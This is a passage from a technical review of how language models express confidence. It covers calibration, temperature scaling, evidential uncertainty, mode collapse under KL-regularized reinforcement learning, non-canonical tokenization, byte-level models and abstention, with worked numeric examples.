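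Putting the model's answer in the user's turn therefore reduces overconfidence without any training. The output layer is the same in both conditions, so the extra confidence must arise in the hidden layers, which compute a different hidden state when the answer seems to be the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also describe two earlier explanations based on the reward. Leng and colleagues found that reward models tend to favor confident responses whether or not they are correct. Xiao and colleagues attributed overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which training concentrates probability on one preferred answer and neglects others that might be right.

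### Calibration over meanings

A model's confidence in a multiple-choice answer can be read from the probability of its letter, but most answers are sentences that can be worded in several ways. A model might say "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and its confidence in Paris is the sum of the probabilities of all such responses. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) estimate this sum by sampling many responses to a question at a temperature of 1 and having another language model reduce each to a short answer. The share of the most common answer is the model's semantic confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if that answer is correct on about 70% of the questions where its share is 70%, and likewise at other levels.

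Nothing in pretraining mentions meanings, so it is surprising that pretrained models turn out to be calibrated in this sense. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it through the loss. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on some group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could scale down every wording of its favorite answer until their total is 0.6 and scale up everything else to 0.4. This would lower its loss by

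$$0.6 \log\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \log\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

per question. They prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type lowers its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn, for which they have only partial proofs.

Whether the improvement is easy depends on the autoregressive factorization. To make all the Paris answers less likely, the model has to change the probability of its first token, before it has written any of those answers. It therefore has to estimate from the start how likely it is to end up with each answer, though not which one is correct. The ideal logits in the earlier poem example contain the same kind of information about later text.

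The theory predicts that pretrained models should be calibrated when they answer in a word or a sentence. It gives no such guarantee when they reason step by step first, because they can't easily predict their final answer before reasoning, or after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, because that training no longer minimizes the pretraining loss. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on four datasets with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Of the six combinations of pretrained or post-trained model with short, one-sentence or step-by-step answers, only the two for which the theory predicts calibration were reliably well calibrated. Pretrained models lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step, even though their weights and softmax were unchanged.

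A small calculation shows why reinforcement learning can produce overconfidence even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Suppose a model cannot tell a group of questions apart. On 60% of them its first guess is right, on the other 40% its second guess is, and the reference model gives the guesses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the guesses have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. By the formula for the KL-penalized optimum, the first guess should get

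$$\frac{0.6\,e^{0.6/\beta}}{0.6\,e^{0.6/\beta} + 0.4\,e^{0.4/\beta}}$$

The model gives its best guess a probability of 0.92 at $\beta = 0.1$ and above 0.9999 at $\beta = 0.02$, but that guess is still right only 60% of the time. Cross-entropy would have penalized this overconfidence, but the reward encourages it, because always giving the best guess gets a higher average reward than sometimes giving another answer. The overconfidence comes from the objective, so a different output layer trained to the same optimum would be just as overconfident.

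Supervised fine-tuning uses cross-entropy, so by this reasoning it should harm calibration less, but it may still do some harm. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a finding by Zhu and colleagues that instruction tuning and synthetic training data are major causes of miscalibration. The comparison of released models by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues doesn't separate the stages of post-training.

### What one temperature can repair

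If a model is too confident everywhere, dividing its logits by a temperature above 1 should improve its calibration. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested this on content moderation. Its benchmark combines seven safety datasets into about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, and a model must decide whether to flag each one. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half.

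The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. For example, if the logit for "flag" is 6.9 higher than the logit for "do not flag", the model's confidence is 0.999. A temperature of 2.7 reduces it to 0.93, and a temperature of 9.0 reduces it to 0.68. Using the best temperatures cut the ECE by factors of 2.8 to 6.0, so most of the calibration error came from the scale of the logits.

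The temperature corrections didn't change any decisions. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items both before and after the correction. With only two options, a temperature also leaves the order of the items by confidence unchanged, and this order is what matters if people review the items on which a model is least sure. Reviewing the less confident half lowered the error rate on the remaining items from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. Yet OLMo had the lower ECE, 0.127 against 0.168, so a deployer who chose by ECE would have picked the model whose confidence was less useful for finding its mistakes.

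With more than two options, changing the temperature preserves the order of the answers to each question but can change which questions have the highest confidence. Suppose a model's top two logits on a four-option question differ by 0.5, and the other two options have essentially zero probability. Its confidence in the top answer is 0.62. On another question, the top logit exceeds each of the other three by 2, for a confidence of 0.71. At a temperature of 3, the first confidence falls only to 0.54, while the second falls to 0.39. A fitted temperature can therefore change which answers on a multiple-choice exam go to review, but not necessarily for the better.

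Further training can change a model in ways that adjusting its temperature can't. Hu also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that was trained on the outputs of a reasoning model and reasons before it decides. Its accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 53.6% for the ordinary version, and its ECE was 0.109, compared with 0.368. Both versions have the same kind of output layer. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning hurt calibration, but they measured confidence over whole responses, whereas Hu measured it at the moment of decision, after the reasoning was complete.

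Confidence that a model states in words gives mixed results. In Hu's benchmark, it was better calibrated than the token probabilities for all six models, but the token probabilities were better at ranking errors. In the MMLU tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, stated percentages were much worse than the probability of "true", with an ECE of 0.68 compared with 0.32 for Gemma 3 27B with the chat template. They asked about wrong options as well as right ones, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Even the pretrained models stated poorly calibrated percentages, so post-training isn't the only cause of this problem. (Developers can also train a model's confidence so that it knows when to abstain.)

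### Temperatures fitted elsewhere, and temperatures for each question

A fitted temperature corrects the average overconfidence on the data used to fit it. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well it transfers to other data. They measured ECE on multiple-choice exams for four models that had gone through DPO or reinforcement learning. They fitted one temperature on similar exam questions and another on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. The table also includes their own method, CALM.

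| Model | No correction | Temperature, exam data | Temperature, general data | CALM, exam data | CALM, general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.175 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.086 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.253 | 0.082 |

A single temperature fitted on data from the same task removed most of the calibration error in Llama and Mistral, but fitting it on general data left Llama and Vicuna worse calibrated than with no correction. Temperature scaling therefore works well for a fixed task but is risky for an assistant that answers all sorts of questions. It is also harder to use for longer answers, because applying a temperature to each token doesn't scale the probabilities of whole responses in the same way.

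CALM changes the model itself by giving every token $y$ in the vocabulary its own temperature $\tau_y$ and shift $l_y$, so that a token's probability is proportional to $\exp(z_y/\tau_y + l_y)$. The training is bilevel, with one optimization problem nested inside another. The inner problem trains the weights with ordinary cross-entropy. The outer problem adjusts the temperatures and shifts to make predictions on held-out inputs as spread out as possible, without using the correct answers. The outer goal alone would lead to uniform guessing, which the inner problem is meant to prevent. Jin and colleagues use a few ordinary gradient steps to estimate how far the weights are from the inner optimum, which avoids the computationally intensive second derivatives that such problems normally require.

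CALM did better than the transferred temperature on three of the four models. But it lowered Mistral's accuracy on the exams from 59.8% to 51.6% and Llama's average score on five other language tests by 5.8 points. Results for those two models also varied noticeably between training runs. On open-ended trivia, with training on one dataset and testing on another, CALM lowered the average semantic calibration error from 0.085 to 0.067. Replacing its separate temperatures and shifts with one shared temperature raised Mistral's ECE from 0.082 to 0.314, so the extra parameters seem to matter.

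Other methods choose a new temperature for each input. *Evidential Transformation Network* (Chun, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier one, adaptive temperature scaling, in which a small network predicts the temperature. The paper's own method uses a network that takes the model's last hidden state and outputs a distribution over rescalings of the logits, then averages over that distribution. Chun, Park and colleagues report better uncertainty estimates on image classification and question answering, with no loss of accuracy. Because the scale differs between questions, this kind of method can lower the confidence of a doubtful answer below that of a reliable one. A shared temperature can't change that order when every question has two options. The method also uses information in the hidden state that the probabilities might not contain. If such a method identifies errors much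 better than the probabilities do, the model has an expression failure, as defined in the first section.

### Whether normalization discards evidence

Softmax ignores the common level of the logits, but some researchers think this level contains the information most relevant to the model's ignorance. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare the logits (20, 18) and (30, 28). Softmax turns both pairs into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, but they think the second pair reflects more evidence because the model has seen more similar cases in training.

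In one experiment, LLaMA-2 was asked to name a US president, and its most likely first token had a probability of only 0.377 because many names would be correct. Its top token was far more probable when the question was about the future of the universe, because the model had learned only one hypothesis. A low probability can therefore mean that a model has learned many good answers or that it has learned none.

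To tell these cases apart, they use evidential learning, which represents uncertainty by a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities. Its parameters $\alpha_k$ work roughly like counts. With parameters (1, 1, 1), each of three answers has an average probability of one third, but the true values could be almost anything. With (1000, 1000, 1000), the averages are the same, and the standard deviation of each probability drops from 0.24 to 0.009. Ma and colleagues use the $K$ highest logits as the parameters and define the model's lack of knowledge as

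$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\alpha_k + 1)}$$

This gives 0.050 for (20, 18) and 0.033 for (30, 28). Combining this value with a measure of how evenly the evidence is spread gives four cases. They include "I know more than one answer", where there is a lot of evidence and it is evenly spread, and a suggestion made without much knowledge, where there is little evidence and most of it is for one token.

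One weakness of the argument is that its example has only two tokens, while a real vocabulary has tens of thousands. If a third token has a logit of 0, its probability is about two in a billion when the other two logits are (20, 18), and about eight in 100 trillion when they are (30, 28). So the probabilities do reflect how far the leading candidates' logits are above the rest. Normalization removes only a shift that affects every token's logit equally.

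Training also doesn't directly make that shift meaningful. If training adjusted the logits directly, each cross-entropy step would raise the correct token's logit by exactly as much as it lowered the others in total, so their average would never change. Ma and colleagues respond by rewriting cross-entropy as an evidential loss plus terms that constrain the size of the logits. But the sum of these terms doesn't change when all logits shift together, so any change in one term is cancelled by the others. In a real network, the average logit could still track familiarity as a side effect of shared weights, but whether it does is an empirical question.

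The Dirichlet parameters also do not reproduce the model's own prediction. With parameters (20, 18), the average probability of the first token is 20/38, or 0.53, while softmax over the same values gives 0.88. The method may still be a useful heuristic for spotting unreliable answers, but it does not recover a belief that was present in the model before normalization.

Chun and colleagues, who also favor evidential learning, prove that cross-entropy loss doesn't determine total evidence, which counts against using raw logits. If a model can fit the training data perfectly, it can bring its loss to zero while the total evidence either stays finite or grows without limit. For example, with two tokens and evidence equal to the exponential of the logit, the logits (0, −20) and (20, 0) have the same tiny loss, but total evidence of about 1 and about 485 million. Chun and colleagues therefore learn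 a separate rescaling for each input instead of using the raw logits.

*Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) proves that every softmax classifier has the form of a simplified evidential classifier. If each parameter is set to $\alpha_i = \exp(z_i)$, the mean of the Dirichlet distribution is $\alpha_i / \sum_j \alpha_j$, which is softmax. The paper also proves that the usual evidential loss approaches the ordinary one as the total evidence grows. When the correct answer has 2 of 3 units of evidence, the evidential version of cross-entropy is 0.500 and the ordinary version is 0.405. With 200 of 300 units, the values are 0.406 and 0.405.

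The theorem shows that softmax and evidential learning are compatible, but it doesn't show that a softmax model's total evidence means anything. The simplified loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't constrain the total, as Chun and colleagues say. The second result suggests that even the full evidential loss constrains the total only weakly once there is a lot of evidence. Hayta and colleagues tested their simplified losses on recordings of spoken commands and found them about as good as the full version for deciding which predictions to withhold. They also cite critics of evidential learning, including Jürgens and colleagues, who showed that its measure of ignorance may not fall to zero even with unlimited data.

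*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether calibration methods benefit from the logits' common level, which softmax discards. The benchmark has nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images. For 28 image experiments that had the original logits, it ran several calibration methods on three versions of the same predictions: the raw logits, the logits shifted so that their exponentials add up to one, and the logarithms of the stored probabilities. The shifted logits lack only the common level, while the log-probabilities may also suffer from rounding when a prediction is extremely confident.

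Temperature scaling necessarily gives the same results in all three cases, and the measurements agreed to the fifth decimal place. Vector scaling fits a separate scale and offset for each class, so its results can depend on the input. On the smaller image datasets, the three inputs gave statistically indistinguishable results, both with vector scaling and with a more flexible method that mixes the classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, vector scaling did much worse with raw logits and never improved on the uncorrected model. Removing the overall level of the logits, which acted as noise, improved its results.

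For image classifiers, normalization seems to discard nothing that standard calibration methods can use. This finding transfers only partly to language models. The mathematics of the common shift is the same, and a vocabulary fifty times the size of ImageNet's list of classes should make vector scaling on raw logits even harder. But an image usually has one correct label, so these tests rarely include the case that motivated Ma and colleagues, in which many answers are right. The tests also measured calibration, not the detection of made-up answers, and none of the methods treated the logits' overall level as a separate signal. Berta and colleagues say they have not yet covered language models. The decisive test would train two error detectors on the same language model, one using raw logits and the other using shifted logits, and compare them.

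Published gains from evidential methods don't settle the issue. In *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim that softmax removes the absolute scale of evidence. They train a small proxy to imitate a closed model's responses, then compute uncertainty from the proxy's logits. They report that this separates correct from incorrect answers 18.2% better on average than the strongest competing method, by a standard ranking measure. But the proxy learns only from the closed model's text, so the level of its logits can't recover evidence that the closed model's softmax discarded.

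Comparing several models is another way to tell whether a spread of probability comes from missing knowledge or from a choice among good answers. If models trained with different random seeds all spread their probability over the same presidents, the question probably has several good answers. If each model favors a different answer, the models probably lack the relevant knowledge. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that such disagreement captures only part of the uncertainty due to missing knowledge, because models of the same kind share many errors. Disagreement captures a larger share of it as models grow, though. In one family, making the models ten times larger reduced their disagreement by a factor of about 1.5 and their shared error by a factor of about 1.7. This approach needs no access to logit levels, but it requires training several models.

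### Fewer different answers after reinforcement learning

Overconfidence and a loss of variety are closely related, since a model that nearly always gives the same answer has a semantic confidence near 1. When a question has several correct answers, the loss of variety is a drawback even if the model's answer is right. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that under common reward and $\beta$ settings, the training objective itself favors this loss.

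The formula for the KL-penalized optimum shows how. Suppose someone asks for a country that borders Switzerland, and the reference model answers "France" with probability 0.60, "Liechtenstein" with 0.06, and the wrong answer "Belgium" with 0.34.

| Setting | France | Liechtenstein | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Correct answers earn 1, β = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.00002 |
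| "France" earns 1.1, β = 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00002 or less |
| "France" earns 1.1, β = 0.01 | 0.999995 | 0.000005 | effectively 0 |

When the two correct answers receive equal rewards, their probability ratio stays at 10 to 1, so the reference model's bias towards the familiar one remains. A slight preference for "France", perhaps from a rater's taste or noise in a reward model, makes little difference at $\beta = 0.1$ but eliminates "Liechtenstein" at $\beta = 0.01$. Any output layer that could represent these distributions would give the same result. To make the two answers equally likely, the developer would have to add a bonus of $\beta \log 10$ to the reward for "Liechtenstein", which is 0.23 at $\beta = 0.1$.

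Softmax does play a part in how training gets there. Without a KL penalty and with equal rewards, every mixture of the two correct answers is optimal, and the objective has no preference between them. But a gradient step on the expected reward changes each logit in proportion to

$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward, here 0.66. The first step therefore raises the logit of "France" ten times as much as that of "Liechtenstein", because "France" is ten times as likely. If the logits are freely adjustable and the steps are small, the ratio has grown from 10 to 1 to about 200 to 1 by the time "Belgium" has fallen to 0.1%. The probability of "Liechtenstein" drops from 6% to about 0.5%, although it earned the full reward every time.

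Softmax is partly responsible for this learning failure, because the factor $p_i$ comes from its derivative, but fixing it doesn't require a new output layer. A natural gradient step, introduced in the section on misspecified DPO, would raise both correct logits equally and keep the ratio at 10 to 1. A KL penalty would also move the ratio back towards 10 to 1 if training continued long enough. Raising the temperature afterwards restores some variety, but it also makes wrong answers more likely, and La Rosa found that it can make some models' text degenerate.

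## Measurements of tokenization: many token strings for one text or meaning

Several calibration studies in the last section measured a model's confidence by the probability of a single token, such as the letter of an exam answer. But the same text can usually be split into tokens in many ways, and one meaning can have many wordings. The probability of one token string can therefore be well below that of the text it spells, and even further below that of the meaning.

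### How a tokenizer picks one split

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. A byte has one of 256 values; an English letter takes one byte and a typical Chinese character takes three. To build the vocabulary, a program starts with the single bytes and repeatedly adds a new token that joins the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens in a large sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. The tokenizer splits a new text by applying the same merges in the same order, so it always returns the same token sequence for the same text. This sequence is the text's canonical tokenization.

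Short tokens stay in the vocabulary after they are merged into longer ones. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary with the six tokens "a", "b", "c", "ab", "ca" and "cab". If the first merge joins "c" and "a" and the next adds "b", the tokenizer always turns the word "cab" into one token, so the training data never contain it in any other form. But softmax gives every token some probability, so the model could also write "ca" and then "b", and a reader would see the same word.

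The probability of a text $S$ is the sum over all token sequences $T$ that spell it:

$$P(S) = \sum_{T \to S} P(T)$$

With some made-up probabilities, the sum for "cab" looks like this:

| Split | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| cab | 0.04 | 0.04000 |
| ca + b | 0.002 × 0.1 | 0.00020 |
| c + ab | 0.001 × 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| c + a + b | 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.00002 |
| All splits | | 0.04027 |

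Researchers normally score only the canonical split, and here that misses 0.7% of the word's probability. Summing over all the splits quickly becomes unmanageable, since a ten-letter word can have up to 512 of them and each further letter can double the number. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing this sum exactly is #P-hard.

### What the single-split figure misses

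Chirkova and colleagues estimated the sum by importance sampling. They drew 30 splits of each text, using the model's probabilities to favor likely ones, and corrected for that bias. They tested a small GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. The last column of the table scales the average gap to a 100-character passage.

| Text | Model | Gap in log-likelihood | True probability of 100 characters, relative to the single-split figure |
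|---|---|---|---|
| French | BLOOM | 0.10% | 1.06 times |
| News | GPT-2 | 0.30% | 1.2 times |
| Wikipedia | GPT-2 | 0.45% | 1.4 times |
| Basque | BLOOM | 1.31% | 3.1 times |
| Tweets | GPT-2 | 1.56% | 8.4 times |
| Transcribed speeches | GPT-2 | 1.99% | 4.1 times |

The gap is below 0.5% in most cases, but small differences per character multiply over a passage. Long, rare words seem to cause much of the gap. On Wikipedia, the canonical split had more than 99.9% of the probability for about 90% of words, but less than half for 0.7% of them, such as "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic".

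These gaps probably matter little for DPO. It divides each response's probability by the reference model's, so a factor missing from both cancels out. The gaps matter more when comparing the raw probabilities of two texts, one of which is full of rare words.

Roughly six in ten texts generated by Llama 3.1 8B contain at least one unusual split, judging by measurements in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The paper proves that restricting a model to canonical sequences brings it closer to the true distribution by exactly $-\log Z$, where $Z$ is the probability that a complete generated text is canonical throughout. The measured improvement for Llama 3.1 8B was 1.4 bits per text, which implies that $Z$ is only about 0.38. This figure is approximate because the paper's fast test for canonical sequences makes occasional mistakes. Unusual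 splits may still be rare per token, since at a rate of one per thousand tokens, 63% of thousand-token texts would contain at least one.

Masking every token that would make the text non-canonical removes these slips. Masking can distort the probabilities of the remaining texts, as an earlier section described, but the distortion is small here because the forbidden tokens are so unlikely. In tests, masking never made the fit to real text worse, and on Wikipedia it usually improved the fit slightly more than exact conditioning did.

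### How well models read unusual splits

Unusual splits also test whether a model has learned about text or only about token sequences. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three post-trained models the questions from 20 English benchmarks, split either at random or into single characters. The table shows how much of their ordinary performance the models kept on average.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
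|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The Qwen results are impressive for input the model never saw in training, but they don't hold for every model. OLMo's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 77.0% to 39.6% with random splits. The canonical split also isn't always the best. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Grouping them from the right raised Llama's accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5% to 70.2%.

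Base models, which have had only pretraining, did far worse when they had to write an answer. Given a request for a recipe that had been split into single characters, one replied "I aam glade tio hear tio hear". But Llama's base model could repeat a word from an unusual split almost as reliably as the post-trained version (90.8% against 92.0%). Neither version could tell an unusual split from a real misspelling much better than chance. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions understand the words but read them as misspelled, and that the base model then imitates the misspellings, an expression failure as defined in the first section.

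Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the problem, and the researchers varied the training format to find out why. Models trained with a chat template or with plain "Question" and "Answer" labels wrote well. Without a marker between the instruction and the response, the share of correctly spelled words dropped from 79% to 7%. The model apparently has to learn that its answer needn't copy the style of the question. The output layer kept the same form throughout, so it can't have caused the problem.

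English is a favorable case, because tokenizers devote much of their vocabulary to it. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the test in 27 languages on six tasks. Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.7% of its performance with random splits and 41% with single characters. The losses were 11.4% and 16% for Qwen3-8B, and 9.9% and 21% for Gemma-3-12B. Performance fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces.

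Random splits are also longer than canonical ones, which might explain the losses. Ghosh and Jyothi tested this by using only splits of nearly the same length as the canonical one. They reported that the losses largely persisted, but the average loss in their figures fell to about 3 percentage points, compared with 7 to 18 points for unrestricted random splits on the same test. Length, or the number of altered tokens, probably explains a good part of the effect. Ghosh and Jyothi also note that safety training carries over imperfectly to unusual splits of the same text.

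### Rewarding the same text in a different split

Reinforcement learning can introduce unusual splits by accident. Software that runs a model as an agent usually exchanges text with it, but training needs the exact tokens that the model sampled. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) explains that if the trainer tokenizes the response text again, the resulting tokens can differ from the sampled ones.

Splitting the same text into different tokens leaves the reward the same but changes the training step. Suppose a model wrote "The" as "T" and "he" and earned a reward. Training on these two tokens makes the token "T" more likely, and with it every other text that the model begins with that token. Training on the single token "The" has no such side effect if the logits are freely adjustable. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) proves that, for a model with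 separate logits after every prefix, no reweighting of the step removes such differences in general.

They then measured the effect in a small Qwen model learning three-digit addition. They computed each update twice from the same responses and rewards, once with the sampled tokens and once after splitting some of them in two. Splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as switching to a different batch of responses did, and splitting a third of the tokens moved it 0.945 times as far. The shifts were partly in the same direction across batches, so they wouldn't fully average out over a training run.

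Ordinary pipelines alter far fewer tokens. When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded responses from four models, up to 5.2% of the responses changed, but never more than 0.08% of the tokens. They also compared complete training runs on the original tokens with runs in which a tenth of the tokens were split. The runs on the original tokens reached higher accuracy in 14 of 18 pairs, but the 95% interval for the average difference included zero. Keeping the sampled tokens is a sensible precaution, but re-encoding is unlikely to explain a large failure of alignment training.

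### One meaning, many tokens

Different wordings split probability much more than different spellings do. Suppose a model's first token is "No" with probability 0.35, "Yes" with 0.30, "yes" with 0.20 and "Sure" with 0.15. Greedy decoding outputs "No", although 65% of the probability is on agreement. If a developer suppresses "Yes" completely and the other tokens keep their proportions, agreement falls only to 50%. DPO alone can cause a similar shift, as in the experiments where probability moved from "Yes" to its other spellings. Summing over the tokenizations of a text doesn't combine the probabilities of "Yes" and "Sure", because they are different texts.

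Sampling whole answers and grouping them by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, solves this problem but requires many samples. Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, propose a method that needs less computation for classification, where a model picks one of a few labels. The usual practice is to keep only the labels' own tokens and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. If the labels are "Joy" and "Sadness" but the model gives a higher probability to "thrilling", this discards the probability of "thrilling".

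Their method, Semantic Softmax, takes the 50 most likely tokens and lets each of them vote for the labels it resembles. The weight of token $v$'s vote for label $l$ depends on the cosine similarity of their rows in the output matrix:

$$s(v, l) = \max\big(0,\ \cos(w_v, w_l) - 0.8\big)$$

Each label's score is the sum of $p_v\,s(v, l)$ over the 50 tokens, and the scores are then rescaled to add up to one. Suppose "Joy" has probability 0.09 and "Sadness" 0.01, so the usual method gives "Joy" a confidence of 90%. Suppose also that "delight" has probability 0.10 and "grief" 0.20, and that "delight" has a similarity of 0.9 to "Joy" and "grief" the same to "Sadness", with none to the other label. The weight $s(v, l)$ is 0.2 for a label's own token and 0.1 for the similar word. "Joy" then scores 0.028 and "Sadness" 0.022, so the confidence in "Joy" falls to 56%.

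Badhe and colleagues tested this on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.574 with the usual method to 0.071 for Qwen-3-1.7B, and it fell to 0.065 for Phi-4-mini. They reported a largest improvement of 8.5 times. On comments with disputed toxicity, the ECE fell from 0.482 to 0.108 and from 0.395 to 0.092.

Some of this gain may come simply from lowering the model's confidence. Tokens that resemble several labels count toward all of them, which lowers confidence whether or not the tokens carry any evidence. A fitted temperature might also have removed much of the overconfidence. But a temperature can't change the top label, and Semantic Softmax also made the labels slightly more accurate. For Qwen on GoEmotions, the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, rose from 0.229 to 0.267. So the neighbors seem to carry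 some information, though the classifier remains poor.

The method depends on similar rows having similar meanings, which isn't always true. In Madl's experiments, the closest neighbors of "seven" were "eight", "nine" and "six", and counting votes for "eight" as votes for "seven" would be a mistake. The method is also sensitive to the threshold. In one test, the ECE was 0.11 at the threshold of 0.8, but 0.15 at 0.75 and 0.18 at 0.85. The tests covered only small models, English text and single-token labels, and the extra computation makes the method impractical for long answers.

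### Byte probabilities, varied splits and byte-level models

One remedy for the problem of splits is to convert the model's token probabilities into byte probabilities, without changing the model. In the "cab" example, the probability that the next letter is "c" is the sum of the probabilities of all tokens that begin with "c", which is 0.04 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.043. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) gives an exact method for this conversion. If a token has four bytes on average, the method needs about four predictions for each one the original model needs.

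*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) presents another such method, ByteSampler, which preserves the model's distribution over complete texts. It also fixes a common error with prompts that end in the middle of a token. If "cab" was always a single token in the training data, the model learns that "b" doesn't follow "ca", so it gives "b" too little probability after a prompt ending in "ca". Because ByteSampler preserves the distribution over complete texts, it can't make an overconfident model less confident.

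It does let models with different vocabularies share post-training. The paper uses proxy tuning, which shifts a large model's predictions by the difference between the predictions of a small post-trained model and those of its base version. This transfers the effects of alignment training without training the large model. The large model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the small one was OLMo 2 1B, which has a different tokenizer.

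Developers can also train models on varied splits. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on puzzles about the letters in words. When the test questions were split randomly, accuracy dropped by 29.8% if the model had been trained only on canonical splits, but stayed almost constant if it had been trained on random ones. Training on random splits did not reduce accuracy on ordinary input.

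Ghosh and Jyothi found a much weaker effect when they fine-tuned a model on English exam questions and tested it in all their languages. Training on 30 copies of each question with varied splits raised accuracy on random splits from 71.8% to 74.8%, but training on 30 identical canonical copies raised it to 73.7%. The relative loss from random splits stayed at about 8.6%. They had only 1,116 questions, whereas Steger and colleagues had 10,000, which may explain part of the difference. Neither study trained on refusals or preferences, so neither tested how varied splits affect alignment training.

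Byte-level models avoid this problem because every text has exactly one byte sequence. Several have gone through alignment training. *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* (2026), from Aleph Alpha, describes models that read and write bytes but group them into words for most of the computation. The company fine-tuned versions with up to 70 billion parameters and released DPO-trained versions of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. On average, they did well against the corresponding Llama 3.1 models, but the data and architecture also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bytes.

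*Bolmo* (2025) converted the token model Olmo 3 into a byte-level model. Instead of post-training the byte-level model, it added the weight changes that post-training had made to the original. The share of instructions that the converted model followed correctly rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the post-trained token model's 66.9%. What this post-training taught the hidden layers evidently didn't depend on the token vocabulary.

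In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to process every byte separately. The converted model writes Chinese at about a quarter of the original's speed. Its vocabulary has 384 entries, fewer than the 5,120 numbers in its hidden state, so the rank bound no longer restricts its next-byte distributions.

DPO still damaged the model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used it to reduce repetitive and overlong answers, which fell from 11.9% to 7.7% of samples, but accuracy on 300 arithmetic problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%. With an extra round of fine-tuning on the model's own good answers before DPO, accuracy fell only to 92.7%. In a later round, only 0.2% of answers were bad, but the model had mostly stopped reasoning before it answered. The researchers blame their choice of training pairs, which had favored the shortest answers.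 The experiment shows that such damage doesn't require a softmax bottleneck, but without a matching run on the token model, it can't show whether using bytes made DPO more or less harmful.

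## Abstention: what models signal, and tests of added tokens and heads

Abstaining can also be worded in many ways. *AbstentionBench* counts "I don't know", "I am not sure" and "I can't say" all as abstentions. Each wording competes with the possible answers for probability, which could be one reason models answer questions they should leave open.

The main rival explanation is that models learn to guess because guessing pays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students facing hard exam questions. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points, so guessing always beats abstaining. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right exceeds

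$$\frac{c}{1 + c}$$

which is 50% for $c = 1$ and 75% for $c = 3$. Without such a cost, training to the KL-penalized optimum at $\beta = 0.02$ multiplies the odds of the 10% guess against abstaining by $e^{0.1/0.02}$, or about 148, if the model can't tell when the guess is right. As with overconfidence, the objective causes this, whatever the output layer. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how existing benchmarks score uncertain answers.

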